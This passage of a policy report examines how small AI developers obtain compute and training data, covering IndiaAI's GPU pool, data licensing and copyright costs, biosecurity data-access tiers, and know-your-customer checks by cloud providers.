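The US National AI Research Resource mainly serves researchers and teachers. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and with technology companies that contributed compute and services. The pilot was open to startups and small businesses only if they had federal grants, which excluded most small developers. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for an operations center, a step toward making the program permanent.

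A California law enacted in September 2025 provided for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud, and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The consortium would also recommend which users and projects to support, so the law does not itself give companies a right to use CalCompute.

### A few large users or many small ones

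People who want India to build its own leading AI models argue for concentrating its GPUs. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that a few deserving companies and research groups should get them, because frontier models benefit disproportionately from scale. The Centre for Society and Policy says that one frontier training run can need 10,000–20,000 GPUs and that India spreads its capacity thinly across institutions. Amazon's cloud business, which competes with the Indian providers, helped fund the center's work.

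The number of GPUs in the pool is a poor guide to how large a model India could train, because the GPUs belong to about 15 companies and do not form a single cluster. A bigger pool divided in the same way would help many startups but might not support even one frontier training run.

Subbarao would divide the compute more widely. He would give researchers in safety and multilingual AI a basic amount with little paperwork, and startups with publicly useful products an initial allocation that could grow with their results. He also warned that first-come, first-served allocation can favor institutions that are already good at writing proposals. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan also criticize the focus on selected companies. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, they argue that the policy backs individual companies without building an industry around them. Sarvam received preferential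 GPU access and now plans to serve models developed elsewhere, including in China, which they see as a result of this policy.

Most companies that want GPUs are not trying to build frontier models. Kate estimated that about 60% of demand comes from startups that run chatbots and similar services, and another quarter from fine-tuning. Measured by number of applicants, this demand supports spreading the compute, but training still uses around 80% of the GPU-hours, which supports concentrating it.

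India can do some of both as long as most of the pool is idle. The conflict is sharper for the best chips, since Sarvam's reported 4,096 H100s would be almost a third of the 12,896 that the first bidding round brought in. The EU's system limits the conflict by letting small jobs through quickly and making only large ones compete, although small and large jobs still draw on the same machines.

The Takshashila Institution proposes vouchers that startups could spend at any cloud company that meets certain technical standards. Startups would get GPUs through services they already know, and in return would have to release their models and datasets openly. Vouchers would remove much of the delay, but startups would lose the lower price that the current scheme gets by auction. A voucher covering 40% of the cheapest Indian on-demand H100 price in December 2026 would leave a startup paying ₹227 an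 hour, compared with ₹84 through the current scheme.

### Eligibility and conditions of use

For startups, IndiaAI's criteria include official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. To be recognised, a company must be registered in India, be no more than ten years old, and never have had a turnover above ₹1 billion. Researchers can qualify through their publications or citations. These rules help keep out fake applicants, but they also exclude a capable new team with no money, unless it qualifies under another category.

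Successful applicants give up some privacy. IndiaAI's public list has columns for each user's name and organization, the number and type of GPUs, the cloud company, the subsidy, the services ordered and the project's length. A competitor could use it to estimate the size of a training run before the model comes out. The list also lets outsiders check who receives public money.

The EU asks for less from its smallest users at the start, but EuroHPC JU expects all users of the AI Factories to acknowledge its support in related publications, contribute to events about their results and submit a final report afterward. Eligibility depends partly on where a company is established. For the older supercomputers, eligible countries include some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine.

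Both pools restrict use mainly by approving individual projects. In India, approval expires if the user does not start within 30 days. Security measures there include regular audits and a list of network addresses from which users can connect. The Indian subsidy covers inference as well as training. Free access in the EU is for innovation, so a startup serving a finished product to paying customers would presumably have to pay or move to a commercial cloud.

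India's plan to sell idle capacity worldwide could bring in users who have not gone through these checks. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, published in October 2026, warned that Chinese developers short of compute would want to rent India's excess capacity while US rules on remote access had gaps. The US government issued its new remote-access rule the following month. A foreign company that rents GPUs at commercial rates would not need to submit a project to IndiaAI's committee, so the Indian cloud company would have to identify the customer.

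## Getting training data, and the restrictions attached to it

A developer can download more free text than it could ever process, but a license for one publisher's articles can cost more than a training run. Meta pays News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, up to $50 million a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. Arcee had raised about that much in total by the time of its largest training run. Small developers therefore depend heavily on free text, which often comes without the rights a license would give.

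### Free and openly licensed text

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has copied billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. C4, the collection that Arcee used to build its tokenizer, is a cleaned selection of these pages. A developer pays only for storage and processing, and nobody checks who it is or what it plans to train. The people who wrote the pages have not been asked for permission.

A dataset's license may not solve this problem. *Dynaword* (2025), a paper about building open datasets, points out that some licenses cover only the packaging, metadata and annotations, not the text itself. It also reports that copyrighted material often appears under permissive licenses on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets. A developer that reads only the download page may believe it has rights that the uploader could not grant.

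Outsiders can reproduce some datasets and download others. If a dataset is openly licensed, they can also modify and share it. Several groups have built large openly licensed collections. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code and books. To test it, the team trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both were competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute.

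This result shows that a small developer can train a useful model on openly licensed text, but not that it can match current models, since Llama 2 came out in 2023. The larger of the two runs used only 12% as many tokens as Arcee's Trinity Large. Openly licensed text is even scarcer in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed collection of German text, with about 155 billion tokens from 41 sources, less than 1% of what Trinity Large used.

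These collections are the clearest case of developers saving money by sharing the cost of data. One team finds the sources, checks the licenses and removes duplicates, and everyone else can use the result for free. Both teams also published their code, so others can correct or extend the work. The quality of the data is less certain, as *Dynaword* criticizes earlier open collections for errors in text scanned from old books and newspapers. A developer might have to pay to fix those errors.

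### What publishers charge

Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20–25 million a year, according to IBTimes Singapore's *News, Media Alliance (NMA) Strikes AI Deal to Pay 2,200 Small Publishers*. The deal lets Amazon train its models on the newspaper's articles and show summaries and short excerpts in its products, according to Press Gazette's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. Meta's contract with News Corp runs for at least three years and lets Meta use current articles in its AI products and train on the archives.

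Book publishers have sold AI training rights by the title. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay HarperCollins $5,000 for each book it used, according to *HarperCollins, Microsoft AI deal sets first public price for training data*. The author and publisher split this equally, which is consistent with the $2,500 per book reported in Fortune's *HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company* (2024). Microsoft can use the books for three years, and authors can refuse to take part.

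At that price, 1,000 books would cost $5 million. If each has about 130,000 tokens, they would supply 130 million tokens, or less than 0.001% of Trinity Large's training data. A small developer could therefore license at most a small amount of especially good text this way, for example to fine-tune a model for one profession.

The news deals are even harder for a small company to afford because the fee usually doesn't depend on how many people use the product. An executive at the magazine publisher People Inc. called its contract with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", according to Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. A fee of $20 million a year works out to 20 cents per user for a company with 100 million users, but $200 per user for one with 100,000.

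Small developers may also struggle to get a publisher's attention. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses published text in Britain, told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers. Many contracts are confidential, so a newcomer does not know what others paid. Quartz (2026) reports that publishers were the less informed side in 2023 and 2024, because there was no established market price and AI companies knew their own need for the text much better than publishers did.

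A license might not cover training. Many publishers now sell live access, which lets a chatbot look up articles while it answers a question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 2 deals for live access or attribution in 2023 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. When The Washington Post licensed its articles to OpenAI, the announcement did not mention training, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*.

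A publisher has more control when it sells live access than when it sells training rights, because it can cut off a customer that breaks the terms. If it sells training rights, it has to choose its customers carefully and limit use in the contract. When a three-year license ends, the publisher cannot easily tell whether the developer has stopped using its copy of the data.

### Legal risk does not shrink with the company

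In July 2026 a US court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Susman Godfrey's *Court Grants Final Approval of Historic $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement*, an announcement by the authors' lawyers, calls it the largest known copyright recovery. The settlement covers 482,460 works, according to Silicon Canals, so Anthropic is paying about $3,109 per work, before costs. It is paying in four installments, the last in September 2027. Several appeals followed the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

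The settlement's price of $3,109 per work is less than HarperCollins charged for a three-year license. But the settlement only resolves claims about Anthropic's past conduct and does not give it a license for the future. The judge had ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, meaning US copyright law allowed it without permission. Anthropic's liability came from acquiring and keeping pirated copies. A developer could therefore have bought and scanned the same books for far less than the settlement price.

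Anthropic could afford the settlement, as investors had just valued it at $183 billion, more than 100 times the amount it agreed to pay. Luke McDonagh, a law professor at the London School of Economics, told Fortune (2025) that $3,000 per work was manageable for a firm valued that highly, but that the case could affect smaller AI companies if it set a precedent for similar claims. At $3,109 per book, a developer would pay about $31 million for 10,000 pirated books.

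US copyright law bases statutory damages on the number of works infringed rather than the infringer's revenue. If the owner of a registered work chooses statutory damages, a court normally awards between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. At $750 per work, damages for 10,000 books would be $7.5 million.

A lawsuit can also put a small company out of business before a court rules. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, in 2020 for training its search tool on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Ross closed in early 2021, saying it could not pay for the litigation. The court rejected its fair use defense four years later.

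Copyright law on AI training is still unsettled, and courts in different countries have reached different results. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) lists recent rulings, including an Indian one that training is fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use. A British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it does not store the works it was trained on. A German court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its model. If other courts follow the German ruling, a small developer could be at legal risk for hosting a model that someone else trained.

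EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. A small developer that collects its own web data therefore needs software that finds and respects these opt-outs. It also cannot count on keeping its sources secret, because a California law requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, *Deterrence by Resilience*, 2026).

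### Collective licenses

In a collective license, many rights holders sell through one body on standard terms, whereas the compute pools described earlier bring buyers together. The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC, 2026) in the United States offers a license for organizations that train AI systems for external use, but its licenses for businesses and universities cover only internal use. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff and later decides to sell it would probably need a different license.

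British publishers are building a similar system. CLA offers a license that can cover training, fine-tuning and retrieval. In March 2026, Publishers' Licensing Services began asking publishers to opt in (PLS, 2026). Developers would pay a fee to use an online store of the publishers' content. Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, reports that the organization wants to serve small AI startups as well as the largest companies.

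The Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit formerly called RSL, ties its fee to the customer's revenue. More than 3,000 publishers had joined by the time Yahoo became its first customer in late 2026, according to Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. Publishers can see whether a customer uses their content for training or retrieval, and can choose which AI companies to license it to. A small developer might therefore pay the standard fee and still not get content from every publisher in the collective.

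RSL also created a standard that lets publishers put license terms in robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website automated programs may visit. A publisher can use it to ask for payment each time a program copies a page or an AI system uses the page in an answer. This could save a small developer from negotiating with each website. But publishers still have to enforce the terms themselves, by blocking programs that ignore them or by going to court.

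A fee based on revenue is much easier for a startup to pay than a lump sum. Mather Economics, which analyzes the publishing business, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15–35% of AI companies' revenue. At those rates, a startup with $2 million in annual revenue would pay $300,000–700,000 a year. It would not owe $20 million, the lower estimate for Amazon's deal with The New York Times, until its revenue reached $57–133 million. Still, giving up a third of revenue would be hard for a startup that already spends more on compute than it earns.

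There is no good evidence yet on whether collective licenses lower prices. The Internet Licensing Collective would not disclose what Yahoo pays, and PLS and CCC announced their licenses without prices. The most certain saving is in legal work. If lawyers charge $5,000 per contract, agreements with 300 publishers would cost $1.5 million before any license fee.

Collective licensing could raise or lower the fee itself. When a developer could use any of several news archives, separate publishers have to compete for its business, and a joint license removes that competition. The News/Media Alliance, a US trade group, negotiates for about 2,200 publishers partly to strengthen their bargaining position against AI companies. But the British and American training licenses are voluntary, and CCC's are explicitly non-exclusive, so a developer can still negotiate directly with a publisher if the collective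 price is too high.

The News/Media Alliance's contract with Bria, an AI startup, gives publishers a way to reach smaller customers without a lump sum. Bria combines articles from publishers that opt in and offers them to its business customers, mainly for retrieval. It estimates how much each publisher's content contributed to an answer and splits the revenue equally with the publisher, according to Digiday's *News/Media Alliance signs AI licensing deal to unlock recurring RAG revenue*. Publishers depend on Bria's measurements, and neither Bria nor the Alliance would name Bria's customers.

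### Labeled examples and other models' outputs

A developer that wants to teach a model a particular skill often needs examples that do not exist yet. It can hire a vendor that pays people to write them, or to compare and correct a model's answers. Contracts normally give the developer the rights to the finished work. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. At $85 an hour, 1,000 examples that take half an hour each would cost $42,500 in wages alone.

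A labeling company usually knows more about a customer's plans than a vendor of finished data does. Its staff have to read the instructions to do the work, so they would see a request for dangerous material. The customer can make such a request harder to notice by dividing the work among several vendors, each of which sees only part of it.

Another AI model can write training examples much more cheaply. If each example has 1,000 tokens and the provider charges $10 per million tokens, 1,000 examples cost $10. The developer then trains its own model on these examples, which is a form of distillation. The developer still has to check them, since its model will also learn the other model's mistakes.

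OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. They have a clear commercial reason, because distillation lets a competitor benefit from expensive training at a small fraction of the cost. They also have a safety reason, since a model trained on another's answers may acquire some of its abilities without the provider's safeguards.

What counts as competing is not always clear. A startup that trains a small model to sort its own customer emails probably does not compete with OpenAI, while one that sells a general chatbot probably does. Many small developers fall in between, such as a company that sells a coding assistant for one programming language. They would need written permission to be sure that their use is allowed.

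A provider's terms are difficult to enforce once the model's outputs have left its servers. The provider can verify a customer's identity, watch for unusual requests and close the account, although it may not know who the user is if a reseller holds the account. It can also sue the customer for breach of contract, but it would have a weaker case against someone who found the outputs in a public dataset and never accepted the terms. Copyright may not help, because US law protects only human authorship and the Copyright Office decides case by case whether an AI-assisted work has enough of it.

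Developers can avoid most of this uncertainty by using open models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that explicitly allows distillation. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 also allows it, but requires developers who distribute the resulting model to start its name with "Llama". Developers can run these models on rented servers, so they pay for GPU-hours rather than tokens and do not need to send their requests to a competitor.

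### Checks before the download

Sellers cannot take back a dataset after delivery, so they have to check the buyer first or keep the data on their own servers. The simplest check is a download page with conditions. On Hugging Face, a dataset's owner can require users to log in, share their email address and accept terms. The owner can approve requests personally or let the site approve them automatically. This creates a record of who downloaded the data, but an email address is weak proof of identity.

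Getting medical and genetic data often requires a substantive review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a large database that links people's genes to their health. For higher-risk datasets, applicants have to sign a restricted-use agreement and get approval from a committee. NIH limits downloads of the most sensitive data and requires researchers to work in a cloud environment. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider this approach a good model for other biological data.

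*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that committees in this system can take months to decide, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. The delay may be harder on a startup with 18 months of funding than on a university, which can work on something else while it waits. Some of the datasets also exclude commercial use.

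### Limits on bulk personal data

Some buyers cannot get American personal data, whatever terms they accept. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", and named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies at least half owned by these countries or by companies based there. The rule applies once a single transfer, or the total of several within 12 months, exceeds a threshold.

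| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 US persons |
| Other data on human molecules, such as proteins | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice data | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 US devices |
| Health or financial data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Listed personal identifiers, in combination | More than 100,000 US persons |

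Removing names from the data or encrypting it does not exempt it. The thresholds are low compared with the size of ordinary training sets, so a small developer with data from a single hospital could easily exceed them.

An American company cannot sell or license such data to a buyer that the rule covers. It can hire a covered company or person to work with most types of data if it follows government security requirements, but not with genetic data above the threshold. For example, a US startup with the health records of 12,000 people would have to meet those requirements before hiring a company in China to label the records. If the startup had the genomes of 150 people, it could not give that company access to them.

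The rule is also meant to prevent resale. An American company that sells bulk data to a buyer in any other foreign country must forbid the buyer by contract from passing it on to a country of concern, and must report known or suspected violations within 14 days. But the seller has no technical way to track the copies, so it may never learn of a violation.

### Proposals for pathogen data

The case for restricting pathogen data is that a biological AI model's abilities depend on its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model did poorly on tasks related to human viruses. But the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) found that fine-tuning may undo this kind of safeguard. Leaving the data out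 of one model therefore gives limited protection if anyone can still download the data.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. Each level keeps the controls of the one below it and adds new ones.

| Level | Type of data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, activity logs, download limits |
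| 2 | Data on how certain animal viruses spread and survive | Verified identity, hardware security keys |
| 3 | Data on the dangerous traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, controlled environment |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural viruses | Screening in advance, strictest controls in the same environment |

The levels would apply only to new data, so they would not restrict data already public. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in Science in February 2026, also limits its proposal to a narrow set of data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the Science article, as saying that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where people can download it anonymously.

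One objection is that the rules could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that such controls might have restricted early studies of how mutations affected the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help only after officials had recognized the outbreak and decided to lift them, and the first weeks can matter a great deal.

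The levels may also not cover the right data. They are based on the assumption that models learn dangerous abilities mainly from experiments that measure what a virus does. Some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels if this became common. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers it unresolved whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a much wider range of biological data.

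The United States has no federal system for judging these risks. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that Congress create an office to set common standards and manage access, and that the Commerce Department consider export controls on some biological training data. A memo from EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, proposes a shared federal access system that would also make safe data easier to find. This could help small developers, because biological data is scattered across more than 1,700 databases with different access rules.

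### Keeping the data in place

A trusted research environment lets a developer use data without receiving a copy. The developer sends its code to a secure system, which runs it on the data with no incoming internet connection. Staff or software check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, for example, lets approved researchers analyze health records in England this way. The data owner can log every job and end a user's access at any time, much as a cloud company can with a rented GPU.

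Reviewing results before users export them works well for statistics, since a table of averages is easy to check. Trained models are harder to review because they sometimes memorize parts of their training data, and a reviewer cannot find those parts by reading billions of parameters. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid users to export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

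A developer could still offer such a model to customers if the environment hosted it and answered their requests. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a January 2026 report by Carter and Butchello, describes this kind of access to models. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the report divides models into four levels of risk, with stricter checks on users at each higher level. The host can watch for suspicious requests and keep its safeguards in place. But someone has to pay for the servers for as long as people use the model, and small research groups often lack the money and expertise to host one.

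The environment also needs enough GPUs to train a model. Existing environments mostly serve health research rather than large training runs, so Bloomfield and colleagues expect that some would need special clusters or help from a hyperscaler. They want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use for a fee. A developer that needs restricted data would then have to train on that platform's GPUs, even if it had found cheaper ones elsewhere.

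## What a compute supplier can check, see and refuse

Because a cloud company keeps the GPUs it rents out, it can check a customer before and during the rental. How closely it checks depends largely on the size of the order. A customer renting a single server may be able to start within minutes, while a large order usually goes through a sales team.

### From sign-up to suspension

In 2021, companies and other commenters told the US government that cloud providers did not all ask new customers the same questions but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A working credit card shows that a bank has accepted the cardholder as a customer, but someone else may use the GPUs.

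Some providers collect much more. Heim and colleagues looked at the privacy policies of three hyperscalers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and three neoclouds (CoreWeave, Lambda and Fluidstack). The information such providers collect includes names, phone numbers, government identity documents, bank details, tax numbers, and the customer's location, device and network address. But the neoclouds' policies dated from 2022, before the boom in GPU rental, and a company may not ask every customer for everything its privacy policy lists. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. On a marketplace, customers normally register with the marketplace, so the owner of a machine may know nothing about the person using it.

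A supplier can verify a company by comparing its incorporation papers and address with government registers and asking who ultimately owns or controls it (its beneficial owners). Under a common US test, a beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. In a startup with five equal founders, no one reaches 25%, so the supplier has to find out who makes the decisions. These checks can show that the company exists and that its papers are consistent. They are weaker evidence that the named owners are the real ones, especially now that AI can produce convincing identity documents.

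The supplier can then compare the names with official lists, such as the Treasury Department's list of sanctioned people and companies. This catches customers that a government has already identified, but it misses a new company that secretly acts for a listed one. It can also wrongly block someone who shares a listed person's name.

The supplier can ask what the customer wants the GPUs for. It cannot confirm most answers, but it can check whether the order fits them. An order for 2,048 GPUs on one fast network does not fit a plan to fine-tune a small model. But a company fine-tuning a model to find security flaws could order the same servers as a criminal fine-tuning one to exploit them.

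A quota limits how much compute an account can use before someone at the supplier has reviewed the account. At the hyperscalers, new accounts usually start with a low GPU quota, often zero, and customers have to request an increase. Quotas limit the harm from a mistake in the earlier checks, but they do little to stop misuse that needs only one server.

Once the rental starts, the supplier records the type and number of GPUs and the hours used. Customers can hardly falsify these records because the supplier produces them. The records show how much an account used, but not who was using the account.

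Suppliers can also look for unusual use, such as a sudden jump in GPU-hours or a connection from an unexpected country. This is often innocent, especially among small developers, which tend to work in bursts. A team that starts its first large training run after weeks of small experiments may look much like a thief who has taken over an account.

If the supplier is not satisfied, it can stop one job, reduce the number of GPUs or close the account. Suspension takes effect immediately, but only at that supplier, and it does not recover a model that the customer has already downloaded. The supplier can also report the customer to the authorities, who may be able to combine the report with intelligence or other companies' records. Cloud companies are already legally required to report child sexual abuse material. A central question in the proposals below is whether they should also have to report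 certain AI training runs.

### Stricter checks for the largest customers

Egan and Heim would reserve the most thorough checks for customers whose total computing, measured in operations, exceeds a threshold. A supplier can estimate this total from the type of chip and the hours billed. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Because a supplier does not always know in advance how much a customer will use, it would set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

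Above the threshold, the supplier would collect the names of directors and board members, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It would verify these against government registers, ask for a general description of the project and, where relevant, investigate anyone subletting the compute. It would also keep records of the customers it refused.

The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and suppliers would have to report any customer that matched one. Possible signs of high risk include strong links to a country of concern, an unclear source of money, and a request for much more compute than the leading models normally need.

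GPT-4's training is commonly estimated to have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, some 15 times as many as Arcee's largest run, so most small developers would fall below this threshold. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and they would leave those models to other safeguards.

The threshold would also need regular review, since better training methods produce the same abilities with less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering such thresholds when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. The checks would then continue to cover the same abilities, but would gradually apply to smaller developers too.

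Egan and Heim take several lessons from banking, where governments have required customer checks for decades. One is that rules achieve little without penalties. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but customers also became more evasive.

Some customers avoided the reporting requirement for transactions above $10,000 by making several smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. A public compute threshold would create a similar incentive, so suppliers would need a way to tell when one customer is behind several accounts.

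Banks have not solved the problem of shell companies either. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies easier to detect. But the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025, so the rule now helps much less.

Banking also shows the value of international standards, because customers can move to countries with weaker rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards for banks and publishes a list of countries that do not meet them. Cloud computing has no equivalent body, even though its customers can switch to a provider in another country more easily than bank customers can, since they can use a GPU from almost anywhere.

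### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues build on this scheme and give compute providers four roles: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules.

In the first role, the provider guards its buildings, updates the software built into its hardware, and keeps its customers separate on the network. The customer is responsible for its own passwords, staff and software. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and a careful customer could together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. They would therefore set higher security standards for providers that host the most advanced models.

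Keeping records mainly means storing data that the provider already has. If a model causes harm, investigators could use the records to find out who trained it and where. Governments could also use combined figures, without customers' names, to see how compute is distributed across the economy.

Suppose a law requires developers to report any large model they train, and a developer declares that it used a cluster to train several small ones. To verify this, the provider would compare the declaration with the cluster's actual use and ask for an explanation if they did not match. Spot checks might be enough for less risky customers, with continuous monitoring only for riskier ones.

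Providers could enforce rules by refusing to supply a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or by stopping a run that exceeds an approved amount of compute. They can easily close an account, but in 2024 they could not block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues consider routine access to these unacceptable.

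These roles work best when the provider is independent of the developer. Google trains models in its own data centers, and other labs have close financial ties to their suppliers. In such cases both sides may gain from hiding a violation, so Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, whistleblower protections and possibly licenses for providers.

### What ordinary records reveal

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can learn how much compute a customer used and, for large jobs, roughly what kind of job it was, without reading the customer's code or data.

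A provider can estimate the most computation a customer could have done by multiplying the number of GPUs, the rental time and each chip's maximum speed. The actual amount is lower because chips rarely run at full speed and may sit idle. If Arcee's 2,048 B300s ran for all 33 days, the rental came to about 5.8 billion GPU-seconds. A B300 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used in training, so the cluster could have performed at most 1.3 × 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the training run needed a tenth of that.

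The choice of method could matter a lot to a company like Arcee. With a threshold of 2 × 10^25, the upper limit, which assumes the chips ran at full speed, would put Arcee at 65% of the threshold and trigger the 50% warning. A provider that assumed 40% of full speed would get 26%. Arcee's actual training was below 7%. Billing data are therefore better at ruling out a very large run than at proving one took place.

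A provider can look at GPU use and network traffic to identify the type of job. In 2024, training a large model typically kept thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. Activity during inference depends more on when users send requests. In six interviews in 2023 and 2024, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collected such data to improve their services.

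Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Researchers in such studies mostly created the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial data center.

Even a 5% error rate could be too high when large runs are rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are large enough to report, and its software misclassifies 5% of both the large jobs and the smaller ones. It will correctly flag nine or ten large jobs but also flag about 50 smaller ones, so more than four in five flags will be mistakes. Heim and colleagues would therefore combine the software with customers' own declarations and follow up uncertain cases.

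Training methods have also changed since 2024. In reinforcement learning, which many developers now use heavily, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from their scores, so part of the training looks like inference. Heim and colleagues expected such changes and said providers would have to keep updating their methods.

### When the supplier sees less

Bare metal and encryption hide some of this information. In confidential computing, the chip processes the customer's code and data in a protected area that the cloud company cannot read. The table shows what a supplier can normally see in each case.

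| Information | Ordinary rental | Bare metal | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs and hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power use and amount of network traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How busy each GPU is | Often | Usually not | Limited |
| Code and training data | Only with permission or a legal order | Only with the customer's help | Only what the customer chooses to reveal |

The supplier can still estimate total compute in all three cases, since this requires only the bill. Identifying the type of job is harder because the supplier has to rely on power use and network traffic. This is a serious limit in practice because bare metal is so popular.

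In principle, a customer could also use confidential computing to prove that it ran a required safety test, or did not train on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use.

Work spread over several suppliers is harder to measure, because each supplier sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues think that splitting the largest training runs this way is impractical. If a new model needs about ten times as much compute as its predecessors, and the threshold is just above what they used, a developer would need more than ten suppliers to stay below the threshold at each one. Few companies can supply that much compute, and slow connections between data centers would delay training. This argument weakens if developers find ways to build dangerous models with less compute.

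Suppliers could also compare records to find customers who rent from more than one of them. Egan and Heim point to a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify shared customers without revealing the rest of their customer lists. Competition law may restrict such exchanges, so Egan and Heim want the US government to publish guidance first. Suppliers would have to treat matches with care, because many small developers rent from several companies during a shortage just to get enough GPUs.

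### The US proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their customers. The proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme because it set no minimum amount of compute and covered free trials and bare-metal servers. Its main purpose was to stop foreign hackers from using American servers.

Providers would have collected every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and network addresses. They would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using methods they chose. The department left out national identity numbers because it considered checking them too burdensome. Providers would have kept the records for two years after a customer last used or closed the account.

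Under this design, a provider would have had to decide whether a customer was foreign before verifying anything, so a false American address might have been enough to avoid the check. The department asked for comments on whether the required information could reliably distinguish foreign customers from American ones.

The proposal would also have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. Providers would have had to work only with resellers that ran an adequate identification program, give the department a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if evidence showed that a reseller was not following its program. American resellers would have counted as providers, although they could have adopted their supplier's program by agreement.

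Providers would also have reported foreign customers that trained large AI models with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have reported such customers to the American provider, which would have passed the reports on to the department.

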